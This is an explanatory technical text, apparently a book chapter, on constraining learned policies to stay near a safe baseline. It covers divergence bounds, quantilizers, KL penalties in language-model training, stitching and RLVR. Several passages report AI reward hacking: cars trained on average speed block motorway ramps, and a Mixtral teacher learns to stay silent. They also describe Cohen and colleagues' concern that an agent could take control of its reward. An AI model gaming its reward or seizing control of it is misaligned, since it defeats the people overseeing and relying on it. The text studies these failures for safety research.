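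A mentor can't correct a learner that mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, because the learner doesn't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues consider X-rays with spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, local generalisation could fail for a learner that compared only sizes. They reply that a better description of the X-rays would place these two far apart, and that the learner would need only the distances, not the description itself. But the distances have to be exactly right, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly is a major open problem.

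A small rise in pressure can make a boiler burst. If the risk of a burst rises from 0 to 1 within a tenth of a bar, L is at least 10 per bar. To keep the added risk of reusing a mentor's answer below one in 100,000, the learner could then rely only on answers given within a millionth of a bar of the current pressure, a difference no gauge can measure.

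## Measuring how far a new policy departs from a safe one

A learner that reuses a mentor's answers needs a measure of distance between situations, while one that departs from a baseline needs a measure of distance between policies. If a new policy is close to the baseline by this measure, catastrophes that are rare under the baseline should stay rare under the new policy. The closeness term in TD3+BC does not meet this requirement because it measures the distance between settings on the boiler's dial. The measures below compare probabilities instead.

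### Four measures and the risk each one allows

Let P(h) be the probability that the new policy produces an episode h, with all its states and actions, and let P_b(h) be the probability that the baseline does. Both policies act in the same environment, so the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio P(h)/P_b(h), leaving the product of the density ratios at the individual steps.

- *Total variation* is the largest difference between the two policies in the probability of any event.
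- *KL divergence* is the average of ln(P/P_b) over the new policy's episodes, in units called nats.
- *Chi-squared divergence* is the average of (P/P_b − 1)² over the baseline's episodes.
- The *maximum density ratio* is the largest value of P/P_b for any episode.

Write b for the baseline's chance of a catastrophe in an episode and p for the new policy's. Each measure limits p:

- total variation TV: p ≤ b + TV
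- KL divergence K: p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)) ≤ K
- chi-squared divergence χ²: p ≤ b + √(b(1 − b)χ²)
- maximum density ratio M: p ≤ Mb

The limits for total variation and the density ratio follow from the definitions. The limits for KL and chi-squared come from grouping episodes by whether they contain a catastrophe. This grouping never increases either divergence, so the divergence between the two policies' distributions over these groups is at most K for KL and χ² for chi-squared. Writing out these bounds gives the formulas above.

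Suppose the baseline has a catastrophe in one episode in a million.

| Measure | Limit for the episode | Highest possible chance of catastrophe | Limit needed to keep that chance at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1% | 0.000009 |
| KL divergence | 1 nat | 9.5% | 0.000014 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1 | 0.1% | 0.000081 |
| Maximum density ratio | 10 | 0.001% | 10 |

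The limits in the second column are in different units, so the last column gives a fairer comparison. A total variation of 0.000009 lets the new policy behave differently in only nine episodes in a million. The KL limit allows a difference in at most about 0.3% of episodes and the chi-squared limit in about 0.45%, which leaves little room for improvement. A density ratio of 10 allows up to 90% of episodes to differ while raising the risk at most tenfold.

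KL divergence constrains rare catastrophes poorly because moving probability p onto a catastrophe that has probability b under the baseline adds only about p × ln(1/b) to the divergence, and the logarithm grows slowly as b shrinks. If the baseline were a million times safer, with one catastrophe in 10¹² episodes, a KL limit of 1 nat would still allow a 4.3% chance of catastrophe. The chance allowed by a chi-squared limit would fall a thousandfold, and the chance allowed by a density-ratio limit would fall a millionfold.

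Total variation takes almost no account of the baseline's safety, because moving 1% of the probability adds the same distance wherever it goes. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy that maximises reward under a total-variation limit raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the baseline is perfectly trustworthy. On a single boiler decision, a limit of 0.01 would let the learner move one percentage point of probability from Low to High, leaving Medium unchanged. The learner would then use High 21 times as often as the operators do.

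If the baseline has zero chance of causing the catastrophe, so does any new policy with a finite KL divergence, chi-squared divergence or density ratio from it. However, by the rule of three, 10,000 independent episodes without a catastrophe only give an upper bound of 0.03% on the baseline's chance b, at 95% confidence. If b is 0.03%, the table's limits allow the new policy to cause a catastrophe in up to 0.3% of episodes for the density ratio, 1.8% for chi-squared and 18% for KL.

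KL divergence also depends on the order of the policies. The definition above, KL(new‖baseline), averages over the new policy's episodes. KL(baseline‖new) averages over the baseline's episodes, which contain almost no catastrophes, so the new policy can cause a catastrophe in 63% of its episodes when this divergence is 1 nat. Behaviour cloning with the log loss reduces KL(demonstrator‖copy), so a low training loss is weak evidence that the copy avoids what the demonstrator avoids.

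### How limits on single steps accumulate

A designer usually finds it easier to limit the change in each decision than in a whole episode. Over T steps, per-step total variations and KL divergences add up, while density ratios and values of 1 + χ² multiply. To stay within the second column of the table over 100 steps, a policy may have a per-step total variation of at most 0.0001, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, a chi-squared divergence of 0.007, or a density ratio of 1.023. With a density ratio of 1.1 per step instead, the ratio for the episode can reach about 13,800, and a risk of one in a million can rise to 1.4%.

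Whether the risk grows this much depends on how the catastrophe happens. If each use of High has a separate 1% chance of bursting the boiler, a policy that uses High ten times as often has roughly ten times the risk over an episode, however long the episode is. But if the boiler overheats and bursts only after six uses of Medium in a row, operators who choose Medium 9.95% of the time would burst it in about one six-decision episode in a million. Doubling the probability of Medium multiplies that risk by 64. A policy that always chooses Medium has a density ratio of only about 10 at each step but about a million over the episode, and it is certain to burst the boiler.

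### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, from 2016, limits the density ratio directly. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the definition, which amounts to the following procedure:

1. Rank the baseline's actions by the value the learner predicts for them.
2. Starting from the best, keep actions until their total probability under the baseline is q.
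3. Choose among these at random, in proportion to the baseline's probabilities.

If the last action kept would take the total above q, only part of its probability counts. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the average of any cost that is never negative becomes at most 1/q times as large. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the examples of a tenfold limit for the best 10% of actions and a hundredfold limit for the best 1%. The limit holds even if nobody knows what the cost is, which makes it unusually useful against dangers that the reward leaves out. No policy with the same density-ratio limit has a higher predicted value, because the quantilizer already gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

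For a single boiler decision, ranked by recorded reward, the quantilizer does the following.

| q | Low | Medium | High | Mean recorded reward | Decisions per burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 0.900 | 0.0995 | 0.0005 | 1.02 | 200,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.199 | 0.001 | 1.04 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 1.20 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 1.24 | 2,000 |
| 0.0005 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 100 |

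With q = 0.1, the learner earns about as much as SPIBB did on the same log but has ten times SPIBB's burst rate. SPIBB avoided this increase by counting records, which a quantilizer doesn't do. The quantilizer's guarantee holds no matter how few records of High there are or how wrong the predicted values are, but it requires the user to know the baseline's probabilities and tolerate ten times its risk.

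According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In the overheating boiler example, a learner that applies q = 0.1 to each decision separately chooses Medium 99.5% of the time, so it fires at Medium six times in a row in 97% of six-decision episodes, compared with one in a million for the operators. Applying the quantilizer once to whole episodes would restore the tenfold limit. The learner would draw many complete plans from the baseline and pick one at random from the best tenth. But over 100 decisions, the operators' episodes all earn similar recorded rewards, so the best tenth average about 103, compared with 102 for all episodes and 120 for always choosing Medium. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions with a polynomial-time algorithm, but it assumes independent costs. That assumption seems reasonable for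 bursts that each use of High causes separately, but not for heat that builds up over several decisions.

The guarantee also depends on costs never being negative. Carey splits true performance into the reward the agent receives and a hidden part that the designer left out, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k under the demonstrations. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's average true performance is at least its average reward minus k/q. If the hidden part can also be positive without limit, a rare hidden benefit may balance a rare hidden disaster in the demonstrations, and a quantilizer might keep the disaster and lose the benefit. Only copying the demonstrations exactly then has a guarantee. The probability of a catastrophe can't be negative, so the factor of 1/q still holds for catastrophes, whatever else the reward leaves out.

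Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards, training each one by cloning only the highest-scoring demonstrations. One task rewarded a one-legged hopping robot for leaning forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers had better true performance than the reinforcement learner on all three tasks, but they beat plain imitation only on the hopper. There, cloning the best 1% of recordings, about 38 of them, was substantially better than cloning them all, while milder selection made little difference. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on Mountain Car and on a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey points out that a quantilizer learned from a sample of demonstrations only approximates the one in the theorem, so it may fall short of the guarantee.

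### The penalty in language-model training

Developers of language models use KL divergence for much the same purpose. They first train a model to predict human text, which is a form of imitation, and then train it further with a reward for good answers. To stop the second stage from producing nonsense that happens to score well, they subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model from before that stage. The training maximises

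E[R(y)] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where y is an answer, R its reward, π₀ the reference model and β a weight that the developers choose. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this objective:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior and the resulting policy as that prior updated by the reward. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, and the update multiplies the probability of every other answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

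The boiler's recorded rewards show how steep this is. With β = 0.2, the learner fires at High 6% of the time, 119 times as often as the operators, even though the KL divergence is only 0.3 nats. The penalty in CQL's theorem is a chi-squared divergence between action probabilities, under which an action's probability rises only linearly with its reward.

A fixed β limits the density ratio if rewards are bounded. If the total reward of an episode varies by at most Δ, the best policy makes no episode more than exp(Δ/β) times as likely as the reference model does. Keeping this factor to at most 10 requires β of at least 0.43 when Δ is 1. If rewards between 0 and 1 add up over 100 steps, Δ is 100 and β must be at least 43, so the reward has much less influence on each decision.

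### What an imitator cannot rule out

The reference model is only an imitation of people. Suppose that boiler operators never vent, and that an imitator gives Vent a probability of 0.5% because it can't rule venting out from the log. KL(operators‖imitator) is then only 0.005 nats per decision, so the imitation looks excellent. But a learner allowed to diverge from the imitator by 1 nat per decision can raise the probability of Vent to 30%. KL(learner‖operators) is then infinite, because the operators never vent. Cohen and colleagues make the general point that two policies can each be close to the imitator while their KL divergence from one another is infinite.

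Their main theorem shows that better imitation may not fix this. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model of the demonstrators and gives shorter programs more prior probability, halving it with each extra bit of length. The argument resembles the one about heaven in the previous section:

1. Take a simple event that has never happened in the agent's history.
2. For every model of the demonstrators, there is a twin that behaves identically until the event occurs and then pursues the reward.
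3. If the twin's program is Δ bits longer, its prior probability is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. The two make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data changes this ratio.
4. After the event, the imitator therefore gives at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability to reward-seeking behaviour. A policy that commits to that behaviour has a KL of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, from the imitator over the rest of its life.

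Δ includes the lengths of programs that recognise the event and compute the reward, plus some code for planning. It doesn't depend on how long the agent acts or how safely the demonstrators behaved. More training data helps only because simple events occur in it and are then no longer new, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues consider near-maximal reward dangerous in itself, because a capable agent with an imperfect reward might get it by taking control of the reward.

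The theorem gives an upper limit on the KL divergence such behaviour requires, so it doesn't show that a smaller KL budget would fail to prevent it. If the extra code took 300 bits, the behaviour could require as much as 208 nats, and a lifetime budget of 20 nats might still prevent it. However, a budget of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 208 nats in about 21,000 steps. The limits in the earlier table also give little assurance that 20 nats is safe, because 13.8 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million event certain.

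To test whether something similar happens with a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher talking with a student, who was played by the original Mixtral. Another model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), over which the agent had a strict total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

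The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and a silent teacher can collect many such replies. Most of the divergence from the original Mixtral came at the start. Once the transcript contained a few empty turns, more of them became likely under the original Mixtral too, so staying silent added little divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies, while 10 nats were enough to enforce the silence only partly.

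GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and judged the 20-nat agent better than the original model in 11% of pairs and the 10-nat agent better in 15%. Longer episodes with the same budget had a lower KL per token, but empty replies were just as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, so a low KL per token can be misleading.

Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a policy within 10 nats of the human data could settle on this behaviour only if the teacher kept saying nothing in at least about one in 22,000 such conversations. Cohen and colleagues find that implausible, and conclude that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the human data while within 10 nats of the model. This is an estimate, but it seems right. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can adopt simple, inhuman behaviour while staying close to an imitator. It doesn't test whether near-maximal reward generally requires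 only simple behaviour, and the behaviour it produced, a silent teacher, is harmless. Cohen and colleagues said in 2024 that existing systems were too weak to show the full failure, so repeating the experiment with a much stronger model would be informative.

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrators and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. Suppose one plausible model of the boiler's operators gives Low 0.90 and Medium 0.10, and another gives Low 0.88, Medium 0.11 and Vent 0.01. The pessimistic imitator gives Low 0.88, Medium 0.10 and Vent 0, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.02.

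If the true policy is among the plausible models, no action is more probable under this imitator than under the demonstrators themselves. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrators, and the same reasoning works for density ratios. Keeping more models can make the chance of dropping the true policy from the set as small as the user wants, but the learner then asks for help more often. An earlier proof shows that the probability of asking falls to zero over time. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic problem. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with a group of separately trained models, but are reluctant to rely on that where catastrophes are possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility. Even an exact imitator would only guarantee that the new policy stays within the KL budget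 of the demonstrators, and a policy within 1 nat of operators with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe could still have a 9.5% risk.

### Comparing the situations two policies reach

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations the baseline reaches. *Reward hacking* occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the baseline's. In a traffic simulator, for example, a higher average speed normally goes with shorter journeys, but self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's entrance ramps. Traffic already on the motorway moved freely, while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

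Their remedy is to penalise the chi-squared divergence between the *occupancy measures* of the two policies. An occupancy measure gives the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state taking each action. If G̃ is the gain in proxy reward over the baseline and G the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the baseline, they prove

G ≥ (1/r) × [ G̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²) ]

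With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of 0.5, but a proxy gain of half a standard deviation does not guarantee a true gain, because the lower bound is then −0.125. The theorem holds only if the baseline has some chance of doing anything the new policy might do.

Methods usually penalise the average divergence between action probabilities, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no such penalty can guarantee an improvement in general. In their counterexample, the baseline has a small chance at each step of moving from a good state to a permanently bad one. If that chance is 1%, γ = 0.99, and the new policy doubles the chance, the KL divergence is only about 0.004 nats per step in the good state, yet the new policy spends a third more of its discounted time in the bad one. When the horizon is longer and each step therefore matters less, the per-step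 penalty can become arbitrarily small while the harm stays about the same. Adding the divergences over the episode instead of averaging them would avoid this, since 50 such steps come to 0.2 nats.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on proxy rewards in five environments. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy omitted the political cost of restrictions. In the glucose task, where the policy gives insulin to simulated diabetic patients, the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. For the language model, a larger reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

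| Task | Baseline | No penalty | KL between actions | Chi-squared between occupancies | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

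The difference between penalising actions and penalising occupancies is clearest in the glucose task. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the baseline's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising occupancies achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, while penalising actions achieved none. Penalising occupancies achieved only 11% on the pandemic task, where KL between the states visited did better than chi-squared. For a language model that gives a single answer, comparing actions is the same as comparing occupancies, so that row compares only KL with chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy comparisons to differ once training covers longer conversations and tool use.

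These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. The theorem gives a recommended weight, but calculating it requires r, and finding r requires some knowledge of the true reward in the situations the baseline encounters. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a proxy.

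A limit on the divergence between occupancy measures constrains rare catastrophes less than the same limit on the divergence between whole episodes. Suppose a baseline bursts the boiler once in a million episodes of 100 steps, so one step in 100 million contains a burst. Ignoring discounting, a chi-squared divergence of 1 between occupancies allows that share to rise to about one in 10,000, or up to a 1% chance of a burst per episode. The same divergence between whole episodes allows a 0.1% chance. Occupancies also ignore the order of events, as do the feature totals in Lindner and colleagues' method, so they can miss overheating unless the state includes the boiler's temperature.

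A learner also has to estimate the divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues train a network to distinguish the situations the new policy encounters from those the baseline encounters, then estimate the density ratio from the network's outputs. In the glucose task, unhealthy patients soon become common in the new policy's data, so the network has many examples to learn from. A burst that occurs in one step in 100 million would almost certainly be missing from the baseline's sample, and probably from the new policy's, so the network would have no examples from which to estimate how much more likely the burst had become.

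## How much a policy can improve without leaving its data

Counting records, valuing uncertain actions pessimistically and limiting divergence all make a learner safer by restricting what it can do. The obvious objection is that they also stop it from becoming much better than the operators it learned from. The argument has three premises:

- a guarantee covers only policies that stay close to the data;
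- the best policy is far from the data;
- a policy that stays close to the data performs about as well as whoever produced them.

If all three are true, a policy with a guarantee can't be much better than its source, but each is false in some cases. A guarantee may require only that the log contain enough records of each action the policy takes, so the policy can still behave very differently from the operators. The best policy may consist entirely of recorded actions, as on the small grid where SPIBB came close to the optimum. And when a log mixes good and bad decisions, a learner that keeps the good ones can do much better than the log's average. The objection is strongest when the best policy needs an action that isn't in the log.

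### Competing with the best policy the data cover

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse a pessimistic learner for tasks with a fixed number of steps. It starts at the last step and works backwards:

1. For each state and action, estimate from the log the reward plus the value of the next state.
2. Subtract Γ(s, a), an upper bound on how wrong that estimate could be.
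3. Choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value when working out the step before.

If all the error bounds hold, then

ρ(π*) − ρ(π) ≤ 2 × E[ Σ Γ(s, a) ]

where π* is the best policy, π is the learner's, and the average is over the runs that π* would produce. The proof rests on two facts. After the subtraction, the learner never overestimates its own policy. It may underestimate the best policy, but by at most twice the error bounds along that policy's path. Since it picks whatever looks best after the subtraction, its true return can't fall further behind than that.

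The guarantee depends only on the uncertainty along the path of the best policy, π*. The log can be poor everywhere else, because pessimism can only lower the estimated value of poorly recorded actions. The learned policy also doesn't have to resemble the operators' behavior. The same proof works if any other policy replaces π*, so the guarantee holds against every policy at once, and it is informative for those that the data cover well. If that other policy is the baseline, the result is a form of safe policy improvement.

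Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, express this through the coverage ratio C from the first section, which is about 10 for always choosing Medium and 2,000 for always choosing High. For a single repeated decision, the possible shortfall against a target action grows with √(C/N), where N is the size of the log, so it is about 14 times as large for High as for Medium.

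Their algorithm penalises actions with few records, much like the κ/√n penalty in the earlier boiler example. If rewards lie between 0 and 2, it chooses Medium, whose true mean reward is at least 1.10 with 95% confidence, compared with the baseline's 1.02. Over 100 decisions, any sensible limit on the density ratio of whole episodes would rule out this policy, but the guarantee still holds because each single decision has plenty of records.

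Plain imitation can do better than this when the data come from an expert. If the best action makes up more than half of the log, the error of a learner that picks the most common action shrinks exponentially with N. If the best action is rarer, this learner can fail completely, and on the boiler it picks Low.

Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound is much weaker for longer tasks. It is proportional to √(SC/((1 − γ)⁵N)), where S is the number of states. With one state, C = 10 and γ = 0.99, reducing the bound to one unit of return would take about 100 billion records, ignoring constants and logarithms. Like SPIBB's theorem, the bound describes the worst case.

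### Stitching two mediocre runs together

A learner can do better than every run in its log. Suppose each run of the boiler has two stages, a start-up and an evening load, and the boiler is at normal pressure between them.

| | Start-up | Evening load | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day crew | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Night crew | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Day crew's start-up, night crew's evening | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Working backwards, the learner calculates that normal pressure is worth 5, because the night crew's method earns that much from there. The day crew's start-up is then worth 5 + 5 = 10, and the night crew's is worth 1 + 5 = 6. The learner therefore combines the day crew's start-up with the night crew's method, producing a run that nobody has made. Researchers call this *stitching*. A clone that reproduced how often the crews took each action would average 6, as would one that copied only the best complete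 runs.

The guarantee extends to the new route because records are counted separately for each situation and action. Each of the route's decisions appears in half of the recorded runs, so C is 2. With 1,000 runs from each crew and possible rewards of 0 to 10 per stage, the learner's pessimistic value for the route is about 9.0, well above either crew's 6. The test that reweights complete trajectories couldn't assess this route because no recorded run follows it.

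Stitching can also create a new danger. Suppose the day crew's start-up leaves the metal hot, and the night crew's firing is harmless only on cool metal. Both crews have clean records, but following the day crew's start-up with the night crew's firing bursts the boiler. The guarantee covers this danger only if the recorded state includes the metal's temperature. If the log omits it, the learner treats the combination as well tested, although nobody has tried it. An engineer could reasonably check every join between recorded runs before allowing it, particularly where the crews acted differently before the join.

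### Actions nobody recorded

Stitching rearranges recorded decisions, so it can't supply a missing one. Rashidinejad and colleagues' algorithm gives an unrecorded action an estimated reward of zero and then subtracts the largest possible reward, so it always ranks Vent last. If venting were worth 5 per decision, Γ would be as large as the whole range of rewards on the best policy's path, and Jin and colleagues' bound would guarantee nothing. Jin and colleagues also prove that, for the class of problems they study in detail, no method can do much better from the same data.

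In that class, rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, which allows some extrapolation. For example, suppose a log contains only Low and Medium, with the usual counts and rewards, and the engineers assume that reward rises linearly with the dial setting. The learner would predict a reward of 1.4 for High, with only about twice the uncertainty it has about Medium. It could then consider High without any record of it. However, the linear assumption would also lead it to predict no bursts at High because there were none at Medium, and that prediction would be wrong. An assumption used to extrapolate beyond the data must therefore hold for the risk of catastrophe as well as for reward.

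### Several small steps or one large one

If one cautious step improves the policy a little, the learner might be able to take the result as its new reference and step again. Choi, Cho and Hong tested this in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (September 2026) using TD3+BC, which trades estimated value against distance from the recorded actions. They trained a chain of policies in which the first stays near the recorded actions and each later one stays near the one before it. Only the last policy is deployed. A number T sets how far the chain may move in total, and each of the K policies may move T/K.

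In principle, several steps can reach points that a single step can't. Choi and colleagues give an example in which the learner starts at (1, 1) and moves towards the best point, (0, 0), with the second coordinate improving faster than the first. Two steps of size 1 lead to (1/4, 1/9). A single step that brings the first coordinate to 1/4 brings the second only to 1/7.

The experiment used nine simulated walking and running tasks from D4RL and 18 values of T from 0.05 to 40, with four training runs for each setting. The table gives average scores on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

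| Total movement T | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

For T above 1.5, one step gave an average score below 20 in 54% of the combinations of task and T, and four steps did so in 25%. Taking several steps therefore makes low scores much less common when T is too large, but it helps less when the user chooses T well. Choi and colleagues picked the best T for each method on two of the three robots and tested it on the third. Four steps averaged 78.4 and one step 74.8. Four steps scored 17.1 points higher than one on the hopper and 8.9 points lower on halfcheetah.

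Repeatedly moving the reference may not explain the gain, either. A control experiment kept all the later policies near the first policy in the chain. Compared with this control, moving the reference changed the average score by −0.73 points (95% interval −10.6 to 8.1), and the effect on individual tasks ranged from a loss of 32.8 to a gain of 24.9. Another possible explanation is that the first policy in a long chain makes a smaller move and also supplies the actions for the value network's training targets, so those targets depend less on untested actions. Choi and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, but don't establish that the value estimates became more accurate.

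A moving reference has a serious safety drawback because the changes allowed at each step compound. Suppose the boiler's learner repeatedly applies a quantilizer with q = 0.1, which may make an action at most ten times as likely, and treats each result as its new baseline. The probability of High can then rise from 0.05% to 0.5%, 5%, 50% and finally 100%. Each of the four steps respects the tenfold limit, but all of them rely on the same log, with five uses of High. A user who wants several steps should therefore measure the total departure from the original baseline, or collect new data before moving the reference.

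### Copies that beat their demonstrators

In chess, a network trained only to imitate people can outperform them, even though imitation has no rewards to tell good decisions from bad. For *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks to predict the next move in human games from an online server. Each network was trained only on games by players rated up to a set limit, then played 300 games against a chess program to establish its own rating. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500.

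The gain depended on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the network picks from its predictions. At the ordinary temperature, an ideal copy plays each move as often as the players do on average, so its expected performance is an average of theirs and can't exceed the best player's. At a temperature near zero, the copy always plays the move it considers most likely, which works like a majority vote. Suppose operators choose the right valve setting 60% of the time. An exact copy is also right 60% of the time, but a copy that always makes the most common choice is right every time.

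In the chess games, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0% on average. Much of the gain came from a small number of positions, as expected if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but occasionally make blunders that differ from player to player.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because those players' moves were less varied, and they measured less variety in that dataset than in the datasets from weaker players. A vote removes only mistakes that voters don't share, so if 60% of operators make the same mistake, a copy that follows the vote makes it every time. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

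Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this *skill denoising* and distinguish two other routes. In *skill selection*, the model relies on whichever source is good at the given question, and in *skill generalisation* it combines knowledge from different sources. All three depend on the sources' collective knowledge.

On the boiler, a vote among the operators always picks Low because it selects the most popular setting, regardless of reward. This removes both their dangerous use of High and their profitable use of Medium.

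### Does reinforcement learning give language models new abilities?

Researchers also disagree about how far training can improve a language model beyond its baseline. Developers often train a base model further on problems whose answers a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The base model is the baseline, and the training data are the model's own attempts. If none of the attempts at a problem is correct, there is no correct solution in the data to reinforce.

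*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but as k grew, the base models matched and then surpassed them. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

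Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read all the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest problems in a school mathematics set. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass a full set of tests. They conclude that the base models could already produce the reasoning the trained models used. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger teacher did better than its base at every k.

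Both curves can be right. For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, and training raises one rate to 50% and lowers the other to zero.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 92% |
| Trained model | 25% | 50% |

Pass@1 measures how well the policy performs when it gets one attempt, and pass@k with a large k measures which problems it can solve at all. A boiler controller gets one attempt, so the trained model is clearly the better policy there. The base model's wider range is useful only to someone who can check hundreds of answers and safely discard the wrong ones.

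Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty to keep the model close to the base model, but this didn't preserve the range of problems it could solve. Pass@1 barely changed, and pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts at a problem, there is a 92% chance that eight attempts will all fail, and training can settle on a wrong approach before it samples a right one.

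Other researchers, including the developers of ProRL (2025), a recipe for much longer training, think RLVR can add abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve a noticeable fraction of them but lost the ability to solve some other problems. The total number of problems it can solve may therefore fall even when it has gained some. Some of those gains may be chance, since a problem with a success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of 256 failures in a row and a 40% chance of at least one success in the next 256. A further experiment provides stronger evidence. Training only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

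*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sides. A long solution succeeds only if every step does. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 60% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts and has less than a 1% chance of solving it in 256. If practising on easier problems raises the rate per step to 95%, the success rate rises to 36%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. This resembles stitching, which assembles a new whole from parts already in the data.

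Less evidence comes from inside the networks. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were negligible early in training and significant by the end, although new features do not necessarily mean new abilities.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do, which seems right. The disagreement is partly about what counts as new, because a language model assigns almost every text at least a tiny probability. In practice, an ability that appears once in a million attempts is effectively missing. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs would overtake the base model, so their results describe the methods of early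 2025 and don't prove a permanent limit.

### When nobody can demonstrate the skill

All these gains depend on a source, or the model itself, having got something right at least occasionally. Suppose a boiler's owner wants to run it at a pressure that no operator has ever held safely. No log covers that pressure, no crew's run has a good half to reuse, and a vote among operators would only repeat their shared guess. The objection then holds in full, unless the skill can be split into parts that people can demonstrate. If it can't, the missing knowledge has to come from a better teacher, an engineering model or new trials.

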